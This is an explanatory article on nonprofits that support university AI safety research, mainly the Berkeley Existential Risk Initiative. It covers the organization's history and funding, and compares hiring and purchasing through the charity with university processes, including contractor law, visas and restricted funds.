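# Nonprofit support organizations for university AI safety research

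## What university support nonprofits are and why they arose

A university support nonprofit is a charity, legally separate from any university, that provides academic research groups with staff, purchasing or flexible funds. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, the best-documented example is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that the researcher Andrew Critch founded in 2017. BERI supports academics who work on existential risks, which are dangers to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Most of these academics work on AI. They keep their university posts, and BERI takes on practical tasks that the university handles slowly or not at all.

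A university's personnel office follows steps that suit a job of several years, such as writing a description, setting a pay grade, advertising and getting approvals. If a researcher needs an assistant for one month, starting in two days, the work can stop being useful before the hire is approved. The researcher can instead ask a support nonprofit, which signs a contract with the assistant and pays the wage while the assistant helps the researcher. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), Sawyer Bernath, who was then running BERI, gave this request as an example of what BERI does, along with paying contractors abroad and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support. BERI has offered such services to academics free of charge, and it calls its standing arrangement with a research group or project a collaboration.

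### Money and legal forms

A principal investigator (PI) is the academic who leads a research group and is responsible for its grants. Outside money reaches the group mostly as gifts or sponsored awards. Gifts come with few conditions, while sponsored awards require agreed work and reports to the funder. The university also usually keeps a larger share of a sponsored award than of a gift to cover indirect costs, or overhead, such as buildings, administration and compliance staff. In both cases the university holds the money and the PI spends it through the university's hiring and purchasing offices, so a large donation doesn't necessarily help the lab move faster.

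A donor who wants to avoid those offices can give to a support nonprofit such as BERI, a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Public charities are exempt from income tax, and their donors can generally deduct what they give. They draw on a range of supporters, while a private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. The status also brings paperwork, and BERI publishes its yearly tax filings, financial statements and bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy on its *Transparency* page.

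If a donor gives for a stated purpose, such as supporting one named lab, the charity holds the money as restricted funds and must spend it on that purpose. The lab may still have wide freedom in how the money is used. For example, if the donation is for whatever the lab needs, the PI can choose whether it goes toward a laptop or a copy editor. For the lab, these are discretionary funds, which it can direct to a new need without another grant application.

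In fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives and controls money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The charity's role goes further than in an ordinary collaboration because it provides the project's legal home, whereas a university lab already has one and the support nonprofit works alongside it. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019) shows why some projects need a sponsor. It called for applications to a new fund in this field that could pay charities but not individuals, so a project outside any charity had to join one, found one or find one to sponsor it.

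### The founders' case

By 2017, private donors had begun to pay for AI safety research inside universities. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, had supported the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, a group around the computer scientist Stuart Russell that studies how to control advanced AI systems and align them with human values. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy also gave $403,890 to BERI, a charity outside the university, mainly so that BERI could hire people to help CHAI. It made the grant because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services (Open Philanthropy, 2017, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*).

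The fullest account of the founders' thinking is the proposal that BERI (2017) wrote for this grant. BERI based much of its case on its small size, which let it make quick decisions about money and staff. It thought this was significantly harder for larger institutions. BERI's policy was to try out new contractors and employees on a smaller project, typically for two months, before offering them work that needed a long introduction, and it budgeted for several trials per role. It also had few restrictions on what it could fund, which could include office snacks and better desks.

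A nonprofit independent of any one university could also help several organizations and move faster than a university allows, according to *March 2017* (2017), a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund. The charitable fund gave BERI $14,838 that month.

The proposal also contains an argument about careers. Young academics advance mainly by writing papers. Turning a theoretical algorithm into working code, reproducing someone else's result or cleaning up a software package for release may help the group a great deal, but it does little for the career of a student who spends a month on it. A contractor who hopes for a job in industry can show the same work to an employer. BERI therefore wanted to hire a machine-learning engineer, a Python programmer, an illustrator, an event coordinator and a typesetter for CHAI. On this reasoning, CHAI would have had a use for outside engineers even at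 a university with an excellent personnel office. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI a further $250,000 for research engineers dedicated to CHAI, after conversations with professors and students.

BERI also hoped to improve morale. It argued that researchers who get unusual help from people who believe in their work should feel less like typical academics and more like people with real backing.

In mid-2017, BERI was a few months old and described two pieces of finished or continuing work, both for CHAI. The first was helping with CHAI's first annual workshop, held on Friday and Saturday, 5 and 6 May 2017, at short notice and outside the department's working hours. University staff could not help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator who could. Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who assisted Russell, wrote in support that a collaborator like BERI could fill the gaps between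 department staff's hours and CHAI's needs.

The second was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, a student researcher, had built the site and used to maintain it herself. BERI lent CHAI a web developer, who usually finished requests the day they came in, so Milli could spend that time on research.

These modest cases support only the narrower claim that prompt help can be worth having even where the university would eventually provide it. Neither case involved anything Berkeley forbade. The workshop's obstacle was ordinary office hours, and BERI filled a gap while CHAI hired its own web contractor through the university. Milli compared the developer's speed with her own, but she was a busy student, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the university could have done.

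The early funders backed the idea because it seemed plausible. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the basic idea made sense, that Critch was someone they knew and trusted to carry it out, and that it would be clear in a year or two how helpful it had been. The manager had not looked much into whether someone else would have funded it.

### BERI since 2017

Critch, BERI's founder, had taken leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, to help launch both CHAI and BERI. He accepted a post as CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, though Critch dates his full-time work there from 2017. He directed BERI as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. Because he had helped start CHAI, which was BERI's first client, he saw up close what it lacked and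 had a stake in where BERI's help went.

The July 2017 grant matched two lines in BERI's budget for the next year and a half: $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI and $162,490, about two-fifths of the total, for BERI's core operations. BERI wanted funding for the whole period in advance because it could not promise contractors a year of work with the roughly $50,000 it had in hand, in pledges and in a small loan.

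Within months BERI had also begun making grants, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records how quickly its grant-making grew. In September 2017 BERI announced a grants program and its first two awards, $100,000 each to MIRI and to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk. An experimental program of computing grants followed in December, when the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn donated about $5 million for BERI's grant-making. Between December 2017 and March 2018 BERI made three grants totaling $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in the same circle, including $800,000 toward a permanent venue. By comparison, Bernath (2020), in *BERI seeking new collaborators*, put all of BERI's support for groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge since 2017 at "over $1 million".

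The BERI Support Fund was formed in January 2018 as a separate corporation to increase oversight of grant-making. Rice recorded this purpose and added "how?" in brackets. In April, BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, led by Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, who joined as a volunteer. BERI did not name any specific activities for the initiative.

BERI has since discontinued the grants program, the Support Fund and the community initiative. The forum post *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* reproduces BERI's announcement that separate teams would take over its part in Tallinn's grants to organizations, with Critch overseeing the transfer. BERI would keep the individual grants that belonged to its collaborations. By September 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose call Habryka posted, was taking over a significant part of the work. BERI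 thereby gave up most of its role in choosing which organizations should receive a donor's money and returned to hiring and buying for academics. In May 2020 it invited applications from a wider set of university groups and from individual researchers.

Sources differ by a year on when Bernath took charge of BERI. The AI safety organization FAR.AI, where he sits on the board, lists him as BERI's executive director from 2019 to 2024 on its page *Sawyer Bernath*. The entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists him as running BERI since 2020. In July 2022, Bernath wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that BERI had hired him three years earlier. He probably arrived in 2019 and took over that year or early the next, so one date may mark his arrival and the other his promotion.

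Elizabeth Cooper became the deputy Bernath was looking for. She still signed *BERI is Hiring* (Cooper, 2024) as deputy director in October 2024, eighteen months into the job. If FAR.AI's end date for Bernath is right, he therefore left the top post in the last weeks of that year. Cooper is now executive director, and Bernath remains secretary and a board member. The organization's core staff was very small throughout. Cooper described the 2024 vacancy as only the second core hire in five years; everyone else on the payroll worked inside one of the research groups. She estimated that she spent about half her time on known deadlines and the other half on requests from collaborators, new ideas and a backlog of tasks.

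BERI, once a volunteer project that lent CHAI a web developer, has become in part an administrative office, and its description of itself has also changed. In *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*, published that January, Cooper wrote that its main focus was university research groups and the tasks that existing university channels make difficult or impossible. On its 2026 home page, BERI lists university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects side by side, and offers both groups financial management, personnel work, grant administration and help with compliance. BERI has also advertised for a new deputy director who can manage fiscal sponsorship agreements and negotiate grants across several jurisdictions, and whom it expects to be able to run the charity within one to two years.

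### Whether AI safety meets more bureaucracy

If slow university offices explain why BERI exists, we would expect similar charities wherever academics complain about those offices. In a 2022 post, Bernath asked whether researchers on global poverty or animal welfare could use the same service. He wrote that it "seems unlikely" that AI and existential-risk research runs into an unusual number of hurdles, perhaps because its researchers keep attempting odd, unpublishable things that confuse university systems. He had a motive to think otherwise, since a special burden on AI safety would have strengthened the case for his own charity.

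Other academics also complain about bureaucracy. Pansieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Academia in the throes of faceless bureaucracy*, published in the neurology journal *Brain*, that administrative work takes up researchers' time, delays projects and drives people out of academia. In Britain, the government-commissioned Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy, led by Birmingham vice-chancellor Adam Tickell, reported in July 2022 that the problem runs across funders, universities and their partners. A writer for the education site EdCentral adds that cutting too much oversight could make funding allocation less fair. Neither the article nor the review compares AI safety with other fields, so Bernath's doubt remains the judgment of a well-placed insider.

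Bernath also suggested that existential-risk research might have more high-impact work at universities, or that poverty and animal welfare researchers might already have an organization like BERI. Peter Wildeford, replying to the post, leaned toward the first explanation. He thought that, within effective altruism, researchers concerned with the long-term future work at universities much more often than the rest do, and he could think of no equivalent elsewhere to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bernath answered that a charity like BERI could help single professors as well as big institutes. Another reader, Aaron Gertler, suggested asking J-PAL, a network of development economists that he believed already gives its members some support, but Bernath had not yet done so.

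The record of BERI's first year suggests that the availability of funding, as well as university bureaucracy, helps explain why these nonprofits arose. A few donors cared a great deal about AI safety, knew the people involved, and were willing to pay for event coordinators and typesetters based on a plausible idea. A poverty researcher may wait just as long for a research assistant but have no such donor to ask.

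## Hiring people through the nonprofit

How long a professor waits to hire a research assistant depends largely on how the university classifies the job. The University of California (UC), which includes CHAI's home campus at Berkeley, separates staff from academic employees. Staff carry out defined supporting duties, such as routine lab procedures. Academic employees contribute ideas to the research, and many of them are not professors. Each kind of job has its own forms, approvers and timetable. If BERI hires the person instead, the lab avoids both timetables.

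### The university route

To hire staff, the lab first has to create the position. UC Santa Cruz's *Recruiting Process*, a guide for hiring managers, requires a numbered position and a current job description before the lab can request a recruitment. A request for a new position covers the working hours, department, supervisor and job code, which determines the pay range. A recruiter then prepares the advertisement, and the department's approvers sign off on it.

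After the posting period, the recruiter looks for applicants with a right to preferential rehire. The lab screens the rest against a written plan, interviews some of them and checks references. The department must approve the offer, which stays conditional while the recruiter checks for past misconduct and, for some jobs, a criminal record. The new employee then joins and gets a university affiliation with the job.

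Other campuses have similar steps. At UC Irvine's social science school, an assistant dean approves both the need for the job and the final candidate, according to the flow chart *Staff Recruitment*. Some steps protect certain applicants. At UC's central office, UCOP, managers must consider any qualified applicant with special preference rights, such as an employee who needs vocational rehabilitation, before looking at other applications.

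An academic job takes longer to fill. Berkeley's academic personnel office assigns non-faculty research appointments to a title series and approves some of them itself, according to UC Berkeley's *Non-Senate Academic Analyst (4856U) 85379*, an advertisement for a job in that office. At UC Santa Cruz, a lab hiring a scientist submits its paperwork at least four weeks before the job opens, according to the university's *Hiring staff, students, & faculty*. The advertisement then runs for at least 30 days before anyone may review applications. After the lab chooses someone, the appointment letter and onboarding take another two to four weeks.

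Most published times are estimates of this kind, which professors can use to decide how far ahead to plan. UC Davis' *Making Progress on Work that Matters* is an exception because the university's personnel office measured part of the process.

| Type of hire | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Academic job, open search | 3 to 4 months | UC Santa Cruz estimate |
| Academic job, search waived | 2 to 3 months | UC Santa Cruz estimate |
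| Staff job, open search | 2 months | UC Santa Cruz estimate |
| Staff job under 800 hours, candidate already chosen | 3 to 4 weeks | UC Santa Cruz estimate |
| Staff job, pay approval to accepted offer | 42.4 days | UC Davis measurement |

The Davis figure had fallen from 48.2 days in September 2025, at a time when the office had fewer jobs to fill. A separate staffing review took another 9.4 days. If the two stages run one after the other, they take about 52 days, close to the Santa Cruz estimate of two months. But the Davis figures leave out the time the pay office takes to decide and the wait between accepting an offer and starting work.

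CHAI has also recruited through the university. In September 2025, Berkeley advertised for a researcher to help with a book on extinction risk from AI (UC Berkeley, *Assistant Specialist*, 2025). Applications opened on 4 September and the job was meant to start in October, four to eight weeks later, not counting time for any approvals before the advertisement. The first review of applications was due on 19 September, after 15 days. That is half the minimum at Santa Cruz, so one campus's timetable is only a rough guide to another's.

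Universities have faster routes for special cases. UC Santa Barbara's *Policies on Open Recruitment* allows an emergency hire when unexpected circumstances leave too little time for a search. But under the University of California's *Search Waivers and Search Exemptions for Academic Appointees* (2024), a waiver should last no longer than necessary, and departments generally can't extend or repeat it. The professor in Bernath's example wanted an assistant in two days, while Santa Cruz needs three or four weeks to fill even a short-term staff job.

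A university can also pay an independent contractor. Boston University's *Research Related Payments* describes two ways to do this for grant-funded work worth up to $25,000 and lasting less than a year. In both, the payments office must first decide whether the person really is a contractor. One way has fewer steps but more paper, and the office rejects forms that arrive after the work is done. The other uses the electronic purchasing system, which pays invoices after 30 days. Berkeley Lab (2026), a national laboratory that UC manages, allows consultants only for short or intermittent work that its own employees can't do as effectively.

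Budget trouble can slow all of this down. UC froze hiring across its campuses in March 2025. At Riverside, departments that had no list of candidates to interview by the end of the month needed the provost's approval, which the campus said could take up to a week (Inside UCR, *Campus response to systemwide hiring freeze*, 2025). The freeze there did not apply to postdocs, agency temps or independent contractors. UC's agriculture division, UC ANR, also exempted jobs fully funded by a contract or grant. Its list of exceptions did not include gifts, so under similar rules a lab funded by donations would have a harder time hiring than one with a federal grant.

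In UC Berkeley's *VCR Hiring Freeze Exception Request Form* (2025), the research office required managers to explain the risk of leaving the job empty, consider whether existing staff could cover it, and rate their confidence in the funding from one to five. A fund manager then had to approve the request. *UCLA professors express concern over new hiring review, limited student research* (Muchnik and Suresh, 2025) reported that some professors thought a similar review had affected their ability to hire. Oxford's philosophy faculty had imposed a hiring freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020.

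### The nonprofit route

To hire someone through BERI, a professor or lab manager sends a request, and BERI checks whether the lab's project has enough money for the wage. BERI then decides whether the person will be an employee or a contractor, agrees on the duties and pay, and signs the contract. The lab directs the daily work, while BERI runs the payroll or pays the invoices. The order of these steps is partly an inference from BERI's 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, which lists project budgets, contractor agreements, hiring rounds and payments among the job's tasks.

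Social Good Fund, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for many small projects, publishes a similar sequence of steps. Its *Paying People To Work With Your Project* requires a project to contact the charity before promising anyone a job. If the person will earn $2,000 or more in a calendar year ($600 before 2026), the charity decides whether they are an employee or a contractor, and it reviews and signs any contractor's agreement before work begins. The charity's *Independent Contractors* adds that the agreement must cover what happens to the payment if the contractor doesn't deliver. If the charity turns someone down as a contractor, it can usually employ them instead, even for a small amount of temporary work.

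Hiring someone through a nonprofit does not in itself provide the money for their wages. NOPI, another fiscal sponsor, charges all employment costs to the sponsored project's own budget (*Hiring & Employment*). For a US employee, these costs include any benefits and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which is 7.65 percent of most wages.

BERI must follow employment and tax law, but not the university's rules on posting periods, job codes and preferential rehire. Skipping those rules should save the most time when the lab already knows whom it wants to hire, because BERI can go straight to the contract. If the lab has nobody in mind, BERI must advertise, read applications and hold interviews, as a university would. Cooper spent 35 percent of her time as deputy director on direct support for university groups, including hiring rounds, check-in calls, purchases and payments.

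BERI does not appear to have published any measure of how long its hires take. The nearest evidence is from its anonymous user survey of January 2022, in which one user called BERI "fast, uncomplicated, friendly" and another praised it as extremely quick. These comments make it likely that hiring through BERI felt quick, but they were about BERI's help in general and came from people BERI had chosen to ask.

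### Employee or contractor

An employer withholds tax from an employee's pay, contributes to Social Security and must follow rules such as those on minimum wage and overtime. A contractor sends invoices and handles their own taxes. Contractors are usually quicker to hire and easier to let go, so a charity whose selling point is speed has reason to prefer them. But the law limits that choice, and calling someone a contractor in a contract doesn't settle whether they legally are one.

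For federal taxes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers the whole working relationship. The first factor in NOPI's summary is behavioral, meaning whether the organization controls the work or has the right to do so. The IRS also considers finances, such as who pays for equipment and whether the worker can make a profit or loss, and how permanent the relationship is.

California is stricter. Its Assembly Bill 5, or AB 5, took effect in January 2020, and its main test is now in section 2775 of the state's Labor Code. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring organization can show all three of these things:

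- A. The worker is free from the organization's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B. The work is outside the usual course of the organization's business.
- C. The worker customarily runs an independent trade, occupation or business of the same kind.

Suppose an engineer in Berkeley works full time in a lab, attends its meetings and takes instructions from the professor. Condition A would be hard to meet even though the professor gives the instructions, because BERI has in effect handed over the daily supervision. Condition B is also a problem, since supplying people to research groups is a large part of BERI's work. The engineer probably has no separate business either. BERI would be much safer hiring this person as an employee.

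An illustrator who has their own studio and several clients and draws figures for one paper is a better candidate for contractor status. Condition B might still be hard to meet, but California exempts illustrators, graphic designers, editors and some other professionals from the three-part test if they meet further conditions. An older test then applies, which weighs control along with other factors, and they don't all have to favor contractor status.

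Some universities draw a similar line. Appalachian State University, for example, lets its researchers pay an outsider as a contractor on a grant if that person needs little or no direction, has no part in designing the project and won't be a co-author. The contractor must also work in their own time and with their own equipment. Web development, editing and statistical analysis can fit these conditions. Helping plan experiments and write the paper doesn't, though this may be the help an AI safety lab wants most.

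Misclassifying an employee as a contractor can leave the charity owing back taxes, unpaid wages and penalties. BERI's 2026 advertisement for a deputy director lists contractor rules, "especially California AB 5", among the subjects the new hire could learn on the job. Which law applies usually depends on where the person works, so a remote assistant working from Los Angeles for a New Jersey lab could come under California's rules.

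### People abroad and visas

If the best candidate lives in another country, BERI can sign a contract with them as a freelancer and pay their invoices. This suits a short project, but on a longer one, local law may treat the freelancer as an employee, and a small American charity is unlikely to have a payroll in that country.

An employer of record is a firm that solves that problem for a fee. It signs an employment contract with the worker under local law. The charity pays the firm, which pays the wage, handles the taxes and arranges the benefits. Upwork, which sells such services, describes them similarly. If BERI arranges this for a university lab, the lab directs the worker day to day, BERI provides the money and the firm is the legal employer.

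FAR.AI employs its US staff directly and hires staff elsewhere through an employer-of-record firm, according to its job advertisement *Research Engineer*. NOPI employs only people who live in the US and can legally work there. BERI expects its next deputy to learn about employer-of-record arrangements, but it hasn't said how many of its workers are on them.

Bringing someone to the US is harder. BERI's advertisement for the deputy's job rules out visa sponsorship without giving a reason. For the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, the employer must file a petition and promise to pay at least the going wage. Congress limits the number of new H-1B visas each year, so most employers have to enter a lottery. Universities and some research nonprofits are exempt from the limit, but a charity that mainly does administration may struggle to qualify in its own right. Universities can also often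 bring in visiting scholars on J-1 exchange visas, which require a sponsor approved by the State Department.

A charity can sponsor visas for the right kind of job if it is willing to do the work, and FAR.AI offers to sponsor them for staff who work in person. BERI has a very small core staff and many short or part-time jobs, so the work and expense of sponsorship could easily outweigh the benefit. A foreign researcher who needs to be in an American lab may therefore be better off with a university appointment, even if it takes months.

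### The researchers for CHAI

By 2019 BERI was hiring people for CHAI's technical research as well as for its events and website. The $250,000 grant for research engineers, which Open Philanthropy dates to January 2019, allowed BERI to hire them temporarily or permanently. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy granted another $705,000 over two years. It describes this grant as one year of support for machine learning researchers BERI hired and two years of support for CHAI.

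The researchers' share of the $705,000 is not public, nor are their names, number or pay. Dividing the whole sum by a typical salary would not give their number, because part of the money supported CHAI in other ways. Open Philanthropy also doesn't say whether the researchers were employees or contractors, or how quickly BERI found them. The grant shows that CHAI's main outside funder was willing to pay for researchers hired through BERI. It funded the researchers for only one year, compared with two years for CHAI.

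BERI argues for hiring outside engineers, who could take on coding that doesn't lead to papers. This argument applies less well to researchers, who are more likely to want authorship and to need close supervision, which makes it difficult to hire them as contractors.

BERI advertised a similar job at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, for a full-time machine learning engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory on Seldonian algorithms. These algorithms let a user set safety limits that the trained system should respect with high probability. The engineer would build a software library to make the algorithms easier to use. BERI had funding for at least a year, which it thought was enough time to build the library's core functions, and it could extend the job only if it found more funding.

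CHAI kept using BERI for other kinds of help. A later grant of $1,126,160 paid for computing and a part-time administrator to help manage a new computer cluster (Open Philanthropy). Another grant, of $500,000 over two years, covered software and computing for CHAI's interns, along with research stipends (Open Philanthropy).

### The Princeton job

In April 2026 BERI advertised for a part-time executive research assistant at Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory. Jaime Fernández Fisac, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, directs the lab, which studies how robots can learn and work around people without causing accidents (Safe Robotics Laboratory). The assistant would help with research operations, publications and outreach, and ideally know something about robotics or AI. The job was fully remote and paid $35 to $50 an hour, starting at 10 hours a week. It would last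 six months, and BERI strongly expected to extend it if fundraising succeeded.

The assistant would work 260 hours over 26 weeks and earn between $9,100 and $13,000. If the assistant is an employee, payroll tax adds roughly $700 to $1,000. In its notice, BERI says only that the assistant will be hired "through BERI", which doesn't settle whether the assistant would be an employee or a contractor. An assistant who organizes the professor's work every week and takes instructions from him looks like an employee. A freelancer who already runs an administrative business for several labs would more plausibly be a contractor.

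The 260-hour job would fall well below UC Santa Cruz's 800-hour limit for the short staff route. A lab there that already had a candidate could expect to wait three or four weeks. Using a nonprofit for such a job might therefore save a few weeks, and less if the nonprofit has to search for candidates. BERI had to search for this job, taking applications on a rolling basis, and it isn't publicly clear whether anyone took it.

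Princeton groups can also hire this kind of help themselves. Princeton University's *Independent Contractor (IC)* advertised a part-time contract for a software engineer to maintain a group's public leaderboard of AI agents. Its *Associate Professional Specialist* advertised a full-time job combining research with lab management, grants and public relations in another robotics group. The Safe Robotics Laboratory may have chosen BERI because it wanted only ten hours of help a week, because BERI already held its money, or for another reason it hasn't made public.

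### What the worker gains and loses

The Princeton job is the best available case for comparing pay. The conversions below between hourly and yearly pay use 2,088 hours a year, the number on Berkeley's hiring form.

| Job | Hourly pay | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Robotics Laboratory assistant, through BERI | $35–50 | $73,080–104,400 |
| Temporary research assistant, Princeton | at least $50 | at least $104,400 |
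| Lab specialist in another Princeton robotics group | about $34–38 | $70,000–80,000 |
| Assistant specialist for CHAI, UC Berkeley | about $30–34 | $63,500–70,700 |

BERI's hourly rate is higher than Berkeley's, and the top of its range is well above the lab specialist's pay. But pay for the temporary job described in Princeton University's *Research Assistant* starts at the top of BERI's range. The jobs also differ in skill and location, and the two salaried ones are full time, which usually means health insurance and a pension contribution. Ten hours at $50 is only $500 a week, so most people would need other work.

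A nonprofit can in principle pay far more than a university because it isn't tied to a university's pay scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, advertises $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. Berkeley can also pay above its scale when it has to compete for someone. BERI hasn't published what its machine learning researchers earned, so it's unclear whether its workers are generally paid more than university employees.

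Benefits depend on the employer and the number of hours, and a university job doesn't guarantee them. Princeton's temporary assistant, for example, was not eligible. Nonprofits can offer benefits too. BAERI, a nonprofit that employs and supports scientists in fields other than AI, has advertised health insurance with no deductible and a retirement contribution of 10 percent of salary. BERI's terms for the people it places in labs don't appear to be public. A contractor would normally get no such benefits, paid leave or unemployment insurance, and would pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare taxes.

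Jobs through BERI are less secure, though many university research jobs aren't secure either. The CHAI job at Berkeley lasted 12 months and could be extended if performance and funding allowed, and Princeton's lab specialist had a similar one-year term. BERI's assistant at Princeton had a six-month term. At UC Santa Cruz, a temporary staff member who reaches 1,000 hours converts to a career position, but a BERI employee who works the same hours in the same lab isn't entitled to that conversion.

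The Berkeley researcher also has an academic title and is covered by the union contract for academic researchers. BERI provides neither to people on its payroll. The lab can ask the university to give them a visiting title, but visitors are not university employees and the union contract doesn't cover them. This may matter little to a web developer with other clients, but for a young researcher who wants an academic career, a recognized title and a place in the department could matter more than starting a month earlier.

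BERI gives its workers some protection if something goes wrong. Its code of conduct covers contractors as well as employees, and it allows anonymous complaints to an outside professional mediator. But BERI can't discipline the professor who directs a worker each day, because the professor is employed by the university.

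## Purchases, discretionary funds and overhead

A lab buys things far more often than it hires people, and many of its purchases are small. The work a purchase makes for the lab depends mostly on whether the university already has an arrangement with the supplier, and little on the price. A $40-a-month software subscription can take longer to set up than an order for a $2,000 laptop. Bernath gave monthly subscriptions as one example of what BERI pays for.

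### One purchase, two routes

Universities steer purchases into a few channels where they have agreed on prices and terms in advance. At Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that UC manages, these include an online catalog, a purchasing card and a software download page, according to the lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*. A researcher can get a program within minutes if the lab already has a license for it.

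If the institution has no license for a program, someone has to accept the seller's terms on its behalf, which a researcher usually has no authority to do. The purchasing office may want to read the terms first, and the security office may ask what data the program will store. Once they agree, someone in the lab has to match each monthly charge to a receipt and to a grant that allows it.

Buying from an unfamiliar supplier requires more paperwork. Cyclotron Road, a fellowship for scientist-entrepreneurs at Berkeley Lab, tells its members to send its administrators the seller's contact details, the product number, the project's ID and a delivery address. They must also attach a quote, not an invoice, made out to the laboratory. Buying used equipment on eBay requires a formal requisition and approval from the US Department of Energy, which can take several weeks. The department's approval is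 required because Berkeley Lab is a federal laboratory, so a professor on the Berkeley campus would not normally need it.

Berkeley Lab has these rules because it wants suppliers to compete for its orders as far as possible and small businesses to have a fair chance at them. A researcher who just orders from a favorite shop skips that competition.

The researcher could also pay with their own card and claim the money back, but the university may not repay it in full. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, may refuse to reimburse spending that breaks its policies, or may treat the reimbursement as the employee's taxable income. Even a permitted claim takes several steps. *How to Submit Uber Reimbursements for Participants*, a guide from the Holmes Lab at Rutgers University, explains how to reclaim a study participant's fare. The employee registers the card in the university's expense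 system, opens a report, enters the account and project codes, and uploads a receipt for each ride. The lab suggests claiming a week or two of rides together.

The researcher can instead send a request to BERI, which checks that the lab's project has the money and that the purchase fits the donor's purpose. BERI then pays by card, pays the seller's invoice or reimburses the researcher, and charges the cost to the project's budget. Its advertisement for a deputy director lists all these tasks, though not in this order. BERI can also be the customer for the $40 subscription, accepting the terms and putting the renewals on its own card, so the university's purchasing office has no contract to review.

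BERI has not published how long its purchases or hires take. A comparison of the steps suggests that buying through BERI helps a lab most when the supplier is new to the university or when small charges keep recurring. It probably doesn't help with a laptop in the university's catalog, except that BERI's money may come with fewer conditions than a grant. Some of the work the lab avoids moves to BERI, whose staff have to approve card charges and keep receipts.

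### What BERI buys

BERI's calls for applicants give the best idea of what academics ask for. In one, BERI offered to buy equipment, food and software, to hire experts, and to maintain an Uber account for travel. Rides on the account are billed to BERI, so nobody has to file a claim like the one at Rutgers. In a 2023 call, BERI described much the same list as support that would be "difficult or impossible" to get through normal university channels. Many of the items seem difficult rather than impossible to get, since universities do buy software and reimburse Uber rides.

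The spending figures below come from copies of BERI's tax filings on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of US nonprofits.

| BERI's spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | $1,573,815 | $1,195,984 |
| Outside services, other than legal and accounting | $910,289 | $1,253,006 |
| Rent and other costs of premises | $434,406 | $264,532 |
| Conferences and meetings | $244,462 | $147,484 |
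| Information technology | $191,196 | $287,196 |
| Office expenses | $126,397 | $63,544 |

Travel cost several times as much as information technology in both years. But the table covers all of BERI, including MATS, a program that brings aspiring AI safety researchers together with mentors for ten weeks. MATS cost BERI $3.7 million in 2023, while BERI's main program for university groups cost $2.3 million, so much of the travel and rent may have been unrelated to university labs.

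At the end of 2024, BERI also owned equipment that had cost about $709,000. A lab using a BERI computer may therefore be borrowing it, which matters if the professor moves to another university or the collaboration ends.

Payments abroad are a regular part of the work. In 2024 BERI spent $343,498 on its collaborations outside the United States, half of it in Europe, and gave another $286,000 in foreign grants. According to its 2023 filing, BERI signs an agreement with every grant recipient before sending money, checks individuals abroad against the US government's sanctions list, and later reviews a report on the spending.

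### How the charity holds a lab's money

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT studies how people and AI systems interact. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Algorithmic Alignment Group* announces a grant of $30,000 over three years to BERI to support the group. That averages $10,000 a year, which is too little to pay for an engineer but can cover a good deal of software and travel.

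BERI records such a grant as restricted funds for that group. It can keep all the cash in one bank account and track how much belongs to each purpose, which accountants call fund accounting. When Hadfield-Menell wants to send a student to a workshop, he asks BERI to pay. BERI checks the request against the group's balance and the terms of the grant, approves it, buys the ticket and subtracts the price from the balance.

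Most of what BERI owns is restricted in this way. At the end of 2024, it had about $3.7 million in cash and savings. Its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were $4.3 million, of which donors had restricted $3.4 million. BERI could use the remaining $0.9 million for any part of its mission. A year earlier, 89 percent of its net assets were restricted. So BERI can look well funded while a particular lab has nothing left to spend, and it can't use one lab's restricted money to support another.

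Restricted money can also be returned, because the balance a charity holds for a lab depends on the donor's terms and isn't the lab's own savings. In 2023 BERI recorded $389,745 as a "return of grant funds", but the reason isn't public.

### Free services and fiscal sponsorship

In both its university collaborations and its fiscal sponsorships, BERI holds money and pays bills for someone else, but the two differ in who is responsible for the project. In a collaboration, the university remains responsible for the lab's research, and BERI is responsible for the people and purchases it adds. BERI doesn't charge the lab for this service, so if it orders a laptop, for example, the lab's money pays for the laptop and BERI's donors cover the time of the employee who orders it.

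*Fiscal Sponsorships* (Waldman and Adkins, 2021) describes a fiscal sponsor as in effect lending a project its charitable status. Educopia, a US nonprofit that works mainly with libraries and publishers, sets out two common versions in its *Fiscal Sponsorship*. In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project is legally part of Educopia, which is responsible for the project's staff and everything the project does. In Model C, the project is a separate group, and Educopia receives donations meant for the group and passes them on as grants.

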